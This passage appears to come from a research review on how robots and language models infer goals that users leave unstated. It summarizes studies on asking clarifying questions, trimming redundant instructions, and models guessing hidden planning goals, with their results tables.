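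The expected cost of asking about a candidate $s$ is

$$Q(s) = C(s) + P(\text{yes})\,V_{\text{yes}} + P(\text{no})\,V_{\text{no}},$$

where $C(s)$ is the cost of the question itself and the two values of $V$ are the expected costs of any further questions after each answer. $V$ is zero once the robot knows either that it can satisfy everything the user might still want or that it can't satisfy something she does want.

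The tests compared the method with asking about every candidate, using simulated users in four kinds of grid world. On 4-by-4 grids, the method needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions instead of 3.7 to 4.8, or 22% to 41% fewer. On 8-by-8 grids, it needed about 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the worlds, or about 72% fewer. In the fourth, asking about every candidate also took about 3.2. Each setting had only three trials, and the simulated users always answered correctly. Preparing the questions for the larger grids took more than five minutes.

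The fourth step should carry over to relations at the end of a task. If the robot can put the cup on the plate with the cup upright, the handle on the right and the spoon still on the table, it can satisfy all these possible expectations without knowing which ones the user has. It needs to ask only when two of them conflict, as with the spoon on the plate that has to go on a shelf. This doesn't work for accidental relations that take a lot of effort to preserve, but it would considerably reduce the number of questions.

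### Separating outcomes from steps

Users can also say too much, which causes a problem similar to that of accidental details in a target image. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) presents an interface that helps people remove unnecessary instructions. The user describes a task in ordinary language and then builds a list of steps for the robot. A program removes steps that later ones imply, such as fetching the ibuprofen when a later step is "deliver the ibuprofen to the doctor". The user can put removed steps back.

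For each remaining step, the user chooses whether to require the exact action or only its outcome. If all that matters is that the doctor has the ibuprofen, the robot may find another way, such as having a nurse deliver it. Finally, the user groups the steps whose order doesn't matter.

Li and Porfirio tested this online with 61 people and a simulated hospital. In one version of the study, 30 people had to get ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor. In the other, 31 people chose their own tasks. The program shortened the lists by about half:

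| | Set task | Own task |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the user's list | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Steps after the program's filter | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Steps after the user's changes | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Users who put back a removed step | 18% | 40% |
| Users who removed a further step | 36% | 30% |

The shorter instructions also worked better when the objects started in different places. On the set task, the robot needed an average of 25.1 actions to follow the original lists and 17.8 to follow the final ones. Most of the gain came from removing steps, and choosing outcomes over actions added little.

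The program's criterion for a sufficient instruction often didn't match that of people with their own tasks, 40% of whom put something back. Some comments suggest why. One participant wanted the medication to go to the doctor instead of the patient because of liability. Another, who had the set task, thought the patient should get the medicine before the staff got their files, although the task specified no order. A list of final relations can express the first preference but not the second, because it doesn't specify order.

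Distill can recover only what the user wrote down at some point. It does not suggest missing expectations, and its filter does not detect mistakes. With the set task, 7 of 28 filtered lists failed to achieve both outcomes, and the users' review did not improve that number. Distill's approach would probably also suit the lists of relations that programs such as VeriGraph extract from photographs, since those lists contain surplus items too.

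### Letting a language model guess

A language model could suggest the missing goals instead. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested this on 500 planning problems about stacking blocks, making snacks, driving deliveries, and controlling rovers and satellites. Each goal had two to six predicates. The researchers removed some of these from the robot's copy, and the language model had to find the full goal.

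The plan that the user expected the robot to follow was a strong clue to the hidden goals, which were all among the facts that would be true when the plan ended. But many facts that the user didn't care about would also be true then. The plan also relied on false beliefs about the starting state, so the robot couldn't have carried it out.

None of the models asked a question unprompted. In a second test, Sikes and Sreedharan told them to ask questions, and another language model that knew the true goals played the user. The results below compare the models' answers to prompts with the same wording before and after they received the user's answers. "Wrongly added" is the share of the models' answers that contained at least one goal the user didn't have.

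| Model and problem | Hidden goals found | Entire goal correct | Wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, blocks | 33% → 66% | 13% → 42% | 19% → 38% |
| Gemma, satellites | 30% → 37% | 4% → 8% | 17% → 21% |
| Qwen, blocks | 44% → 47% | 19% → 27% | 25% → 38% |
| Qwen, snacks | 52% → 48% | 24% → 13% | 12% → 51% |
| Qwen, rovers | 75% → 70% | 52% → 37% | 5% → 34% |
| Mistral, blocks | 33% → 46% | 3% → 7% | 82% → 88% |

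Asking questions clearly helped Gemma with blocks. But Qwen did worse after asking questions on four of the five kinds of problem, both at finding hidden goals and at getting the entire goal right. Averaged over all five kinds, Gemma's share of entirely correct goals rose from 18% to 24%, while Qwen's fell from 29% to 24%. The share of answers that added goals the user didn't have, again over all five kinds, rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

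The simulated user may be partly to blame. It sometimes listed every hidden goal, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false information, such as that the robot's list was already complete. A real person would make different mistakes. The models, which anyone can download, were also fairly small, with 24 to 27 billion parameters. The strongest current models would probably do better. The researchers left out problems that a model didn't finish in time, so the before and after percentages don't cover exactly the same problems.

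Omitting a relation the user expects makes the robot's goal too lax, while adding one the user doesn't want makes it too strict and can create unnecessary work. Adding "bowl on plate", for example, could make the robot move a bowl that the user wanted left alone, which might leave no room for the cup.

An added goal that is already true at the start is much less risky. If the model wrongly guesses that the user wants the napkin on the table, and the napkin is already there, the robot usually only has to leave it alone. A robot could therefore accept such guesses without asking, unless they get in the way of the stated goal. It could check with the user before acting on a guess that requires moving something else.
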